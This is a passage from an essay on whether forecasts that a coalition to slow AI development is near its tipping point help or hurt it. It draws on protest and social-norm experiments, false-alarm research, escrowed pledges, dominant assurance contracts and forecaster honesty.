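Studying a coalition without running an experiment can be misleading. In the same data, people who expected a high turnout were slightly *more* likely to take part, perhaps because enthusiasts overestimate how many others share their enthusiasm. A simple survey would have suggested that high expectations encourage people to join, but the experiment showed the opposite.

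Other evidence suggests that people are more likely to protest when they expect others to. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite one study which found that mobile phones helped protests spread in Africa during economic downturns, and another which found that students in Chile skipped school to protest when others in their networks did. Cantoni and colleagues object that phones and classmates also pass on practical details, such as where to meet, so these studies can't isolate the effect of expecting others to protest.

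People in the same city on the same day can also react in opposite ways. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues recruited 1,464 people through Facebook before protests by the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and left-wing counterprotests, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. The researchers showed each person either a low or a high expert forecast of each side's turnout. In Berlin, the forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000.

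Among respondents who saw a high forecast for their own side, those on the left were 5.8 percentage points more likely to say they would take part, while those on the right were 6.1 points less likely. Hager and colleagues think social rewards explain the difference. The left-wing counterprotests had music and broad public approval, and their supporters knew more people who protested, so in this account a bigger crowd made the day more enjoyable. But the researchers had not planned in advance to test this explanation. Most of their evidence also concerns intentions, because few people sent in the photograph that would have proved they attended.

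Neither side reacted measurably to the forecast for its opponents. This is weak evidence that an announcement won't rouse the other side. It may not apply to AI, where the opponents include companies and officials who can do much more than protest.

Participation may build a movement even where expecting others to turn out discourages people from joining. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. These students were more likely to attend another march a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. A forecaster who looked only at the first march would have missed this later effect.

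### Correcting beliefs about what others approve of

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) changed a different kind of belief, people's beliefs about what their neighbours think. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

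The researchers then told half of the men the true number. Each man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who weren't told the number, 23 percent chose the service, and being told raised this share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the number.

Three to five months later, wives of the men who received the correction were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6 percent) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1 percent). The study was too small to detect whether more of them had found work. In a separate experiment with about 300 women looking for work, a recruiter told some that 82 percent of young married Saudi men approved of women working outside the home. Hearing this raised the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over a similar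 one at home by 15 points, from 18 percent.

Later work suggests some caution about how far approval extends. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among students at a university in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how mothers' work affects their families. People may misjudge others' views on one question but not on a closely related one.

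The Saudi and Hong Kong results are compatible. The men in Riyadh learned that others would not look down on them, which reduced the stigma they expected from acting. A man's household gains nothing when his neighbour's wife finds a job, so he has no reason to leave the task to his neighbour. The students in Hong Kong learned how many others would take part in an effort whose benefits everyone would share, and some left it to them.

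The effect of an announcement about AI can therefore depend on what it reports. "Most of your colleagues privately favor a slowdown" resembles the message in Riyadh and could encourage a nervous engineer to speak. "Thousands of your colleagues are about to sign" is closer to the message in Hong Kong, and the engineer might decide that her signature isn't needed. The first message also has to be true, and nobody has measured employees' private opinions well enough to know whether it is.

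### Which case rival developers resemble

As more rivals slow down, a developer has more reason to join them in one respect and more reason to keep racing in others. It loses less business by joining. But once several rivals have slowed down, one more company may add little safety, and the last company still racing could take customers from all the others.

In an invented example, a developer values the safety it gains by slowing down at $4 billion if it slows down alone and $2 billion if its four rivals have already slowed down. Slowing down alone would cost it $9 billion in lost business, so it refuses. Once its rivals have slowed down, it joins them if doing so would cost only $1 billion. But if the only developer still racing could win most of the market, joining might cost $6 billion, and the developer refuses again. Whether it joins depends mainly on how much it could win by being the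 last to race, which an announcement about momentum doesn't reveal.

Whether to announce also depends on the form of the agreement. A company can leave the work to others if the coalition is only a loose industry trend toward slowing down, but not if the agreement fails unless all five named companies join. The Hong Kong result is therefore a better guide to a loose slowdown than to a joint agreement with a fixed list of members. Members of the public deciding whether to march for a slowdown are probably most like the Hong Kong students.

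### Claims of momentum in 2026

Several news articles made or considered claims that the coalition was about to tip. The facts in them are mostly solid. The step from those facts to a prediction is the weak part:

| Article | What it documents | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 30 July | More than 1,200 employees signed a petition, and Altman discussed slowing down with White House officials | That support had reached a "historic tipping point" |
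| Cheng, 14 September | Competing companies agreed that development should slow | Whether this was a turning point |

Axios called the tipping point historic because it was comparing the present with the past. It noted that a decade of safety warnings had never produced such a response from the industry, and that company founders and chief scientists were now making an argument once made by sceptics and academics. These observations could both be true of a coalition that is still far from its threshold. To show that the threshold was near, Axios would have had to compare the coalition's support with the support it still needed.

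Axios also listed obstacles. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth was in those shares. Opposition to a slowdown could therefore extend well beyond the AI companies, but a reader who saw only the claim about a tipping point would not learn this. Cheng was more careful and pointed out that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

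New signatures on the employees' petition fell off in the days after the July claim, as they usually do after a launch, so there is no sign that the claim started a cascade or discouraged anyone.

Opposition followed the September endorsements. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, reported by 15 September that Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. On the day of Amodei's essay, David Sacks had already dared the companies to slow down alone. Both men were reacting to what powerful executives had said, and both might have opposed a slowdown anyway, so we can't blame press claims of momentum for their opposition.

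EconoTimes also suggested that a slowdown might suit the leading companies, partly by giving them time to recover what they had spent on existing models. That is a guess about their motives, though a reasonable one. Announcing momentum may provoke this kind of suspicion, because the more a slowdown looks like a joint project of the biggest companies, the more their critics may see it as a cartel.

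### Rushing to beat a limit

A developer that expects a limit soon has a reason to finish as much as possible before the limit takes effect. If a cap on new training runs seems likely in July, a company might bring forward a run it had planned for September. Even a correct announcement that the threshold is near could therefore speed up development for several months.

The best evidence that people will rush to act before an expected restriction comes from other fields. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Landowners near colonies of a protected woodpecker were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to keep the birds from moving in and bringing restrictions on logging. Chinese companies similarly stockpiled Nvidia's AI chips before earlier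 American export controls took effect. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports, so news that it was close to adoption could set off another round of buying.

We can only guess whether American developers would hurry their training in the same way. They already train about as fast as their computing power allows, so they may have little room to speed up. The people who draft a limit can also reduce the incentive to hurry by basing each company's allowance on a date before the announcement, much as the Paris Agreement relied on emissions figures from before a fixed day.

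### False alarms

A forecaster who wrongly announces that the threshold is near may not be believed the next time. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

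In the invented movement, the loss of trust could decide the outcome. Suppose people expect 25 to join and the announced figure is 35. If they move 60 percent of the way towards that figure, they expect 31, which is above the threshold. If they move only 40 percent of the way because of an earlier false alarm, they expect 29 and the movement shrinks, though the announcement might have been right without the false alarm.

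False alarms can also hurt people who act on them. An employee who signs a risky petition because a cascade seems certain may be left exposed when few colleagues join. A company that slows down early may be left exposed in the same way. The forecaster usually loses much less from a false alarm, which is a reason to be stricter about the word "near" than protecting their own reputation would require.

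### Counts, ranges and sealed forecasts

The most modest choice is to publish raw counts, such as the number of signers or co-sponsors, without a verdict. This avoids exaggeration, but it isn't neutral, since a single accurate count changed people's behaviour in the Hong Kong study. That count also predicted turnout poorly, as 17 percent of participants planned to march and about 3 percent did. In the German climate study, about a third planned or leaned towards taking part and 11 percent did. Anyone who publishes a count of intentions should report alongside it, where possible, how often similar intentions have led to action.

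Readers learn much more from a range published with its assumptions. The December estimate might read: "There is a 17 percent chance, with a plausible range of 6 to 35 percent, that a law or contract will limit the pace of at least three frontier developers by 11 September 2027. The estimate assumes that publishing it changes nobody's decision." Readers can then check the definition and the date, and disagree with the assumption. The main danger is that headline writers will quote only the 35 percent.

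The forecaster can add conditional estimates, such as how much the coalition's chance of success would rise if one named developer adopted a limit. These make it harder for that developer to believe the coalition doesn't need it, but they also give it more bargaining power, because it can show everyone how much the coalition depends on it.

A sealed forecast has no effect on expectations until the question is settled. The forecaster writes down the estimate, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the whole text through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The random characters prevent readers from finding the estimate by trying every percentage from 0 to 100 until the code matches. The forecaster publishes only the code, then reveals the text when the deadline passes so that anyone can run it through the same function and check that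 it produces the same code.

Sealing an estimate helps a forecaster test their method, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to act before the deadline. A forecaster could also cheat by sealing ten different estimates and revealing only the most accurate. To prevent this, the forecaster should number every sealed estimate and commit to opening all of them.

| Method | What readers learn now | Likely effect on the coalition | Main risk |
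|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | How many have acted or say they will | Moderate, in either direction | Readers mistake intentions for actions |
| Range with assumptions | A probability and the reasons for it | Depends on the audience | The press quotes one end |
| Sealed forecast | That a forecast exists | Almost none | Selective opening |
| "It is about to tip" | One person's verdict | Largest if believed | A false alarm |

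### Pledges held in escrow

The other methods all involve reporting on a coalition from outside. An escrow lets the coalition's possible members find one another without an announcement. The main example in *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) is sexual harassment. A victim may be unwilling to make the first complaint, because the accused will attack her credibility and she does not know whether there are other victims. She could instead give her complaint to a trusted third party, with instructions to forward it only if someone else complains about the same person.

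The escrow removes much of the disadvantage of going first, because nobody sees a lone complaint. It also makes the complaints more credible. The second person to deposit one doesn't know about the first, so investigators have less reason to suspect copying.

AI developers could use the same arrangement for conditional pledges. Each company would tell an independent agent, in confidence, which rivals would have to join and what limit it would accept if they did. The agent would start with all the companies, remove any whose conditions the rest did not meet, and repeat until no more had to be removed. If a group remained, the agent would release its members' pledges simultaneously. Otherwise it would release nothing, and no company would have revealed its terms to a rival. Because only the agent would see the terms at first, a company would lose less bargaining power by stating the weakest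 ones it would accept. The conditional walkout proposed for AI researchers uses the same idea.

The agent would need the companies' trust. It would also need careful legal advice, because coordinating a slowdown through a middleman could still break antitrust law. A released pledge would have to be a binding contract, or the companies could read one another's terms and then back out.

Escrow can discourage people from acting on their own. Ayres and Unkovic warn that someone who would have complained openly may instead leave a complaint in escrow and wait, and that some deposits will never meet their conditions. A developer might similarly put off slowing down alone because its pledge is already with the agent. Ayres and Unkovic would let victims complain directly at any time, even after making a deposit, and developers should likewise stay free to slow down on their own.

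The agent also has to decide whether to publish running totals. Publishing that four of five companies have deposited pledges brings back all the effects of an announcement, including pressure on the fifth. If the agent publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell an empty escrow from one that is a single pledge short. I would keep the totals secret for companies, because with so few it is easy to guess which have pledged, and publish them for large groups such as employees.

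### Paying people to pledge

An escrow still fails if companies don't bother to make deposits because they doubt that enough others will. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution to this kind of problem in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). In an ordinary assurance contract, people pledge to contribute to a shared project and pay nothing if too few others pledge. In Tabarrok's version, everyone who pledged also receives a bonus if the project misses its target.

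Suppose that five developers must all pledge before a slowdown takes effect. Each values the joint slowdown at $5 billion and would lose $3 billion in business, and a foundation offers a bonus of $100 million. (These figures are invented.) Each developer faces these choices:

| What the other four do | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | $2 billion | 0 |
| At least one refuses | $100 million | 0 |

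A developer does better by pledging whatever the others do, so it no longer has to guess how many will join. If all five developers reason this way, the slowdown takes effect and the foundation pays nothing.

The result depends on requiring all five developers to pledge. If four were enough, a developer that expected the other four to pledge could refuse and enjoy a $5 billion benefit at no cost, the same problem as with the 15 people who feel unneeded. The result also depends on every developer wanting the joint slowdown. Suppose one would lose $7 billion by slowing down, for a net loss of $2 billion. It should refuse if it thinks the others are likely to pledge. But if it puts the chance that all four will pledge below about 5 percent, the bonus makes an insincere pledge worthwhile. A forecaster should therefore be more suspicious of pledges made for a bonus, especially if one member is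 widely expected to refuse.

### Honesty when the forecast can matter

Forecasters may be tempted to announce a number high enough to start a cascade if they want a slowdown, or a low one if they oppose it. Either way, they would be using their readers' trust to influence them without their knowledge. This could also backfire, because people reacted in opposite ways across the field experiments. In Hong Kong, an exaggerated turnout figure would probably have kept supporters at home.

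A forecaster can account for these effects and still be honest. If 10 and 60 are both self-consistent forecasts, it is most accurate to publish both as likely outcomes and say that expectations may determine which one occurs. This is less satisfying than a single number, but it discloses the forecaster's influence to the people it affects.

Most forecasters have little influence on developers, so a blogger with a few hundred readers can publish an estimate without worrying about its effect. A chief executive, a leading newspaper or a government official has more reason to worry, especially because a developer's own statement that the coalition is about to reach its threshold also signals what that developer will do. Anyone with that much influence should publish their definition and evidence with their verdict, and disclose any financial or political interest in the outcome.

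Publishing on a fixed schedule, such as the first day of every month, also helps. Readers then can't take the timing as a sign that something has happened, and the forecaster can't wait for a dramatic week. The forecaster has to publish even in months when the estimate falls, and if a forecast of "near" turns out to be wrong, the correction should be as prominent as the original announcement.
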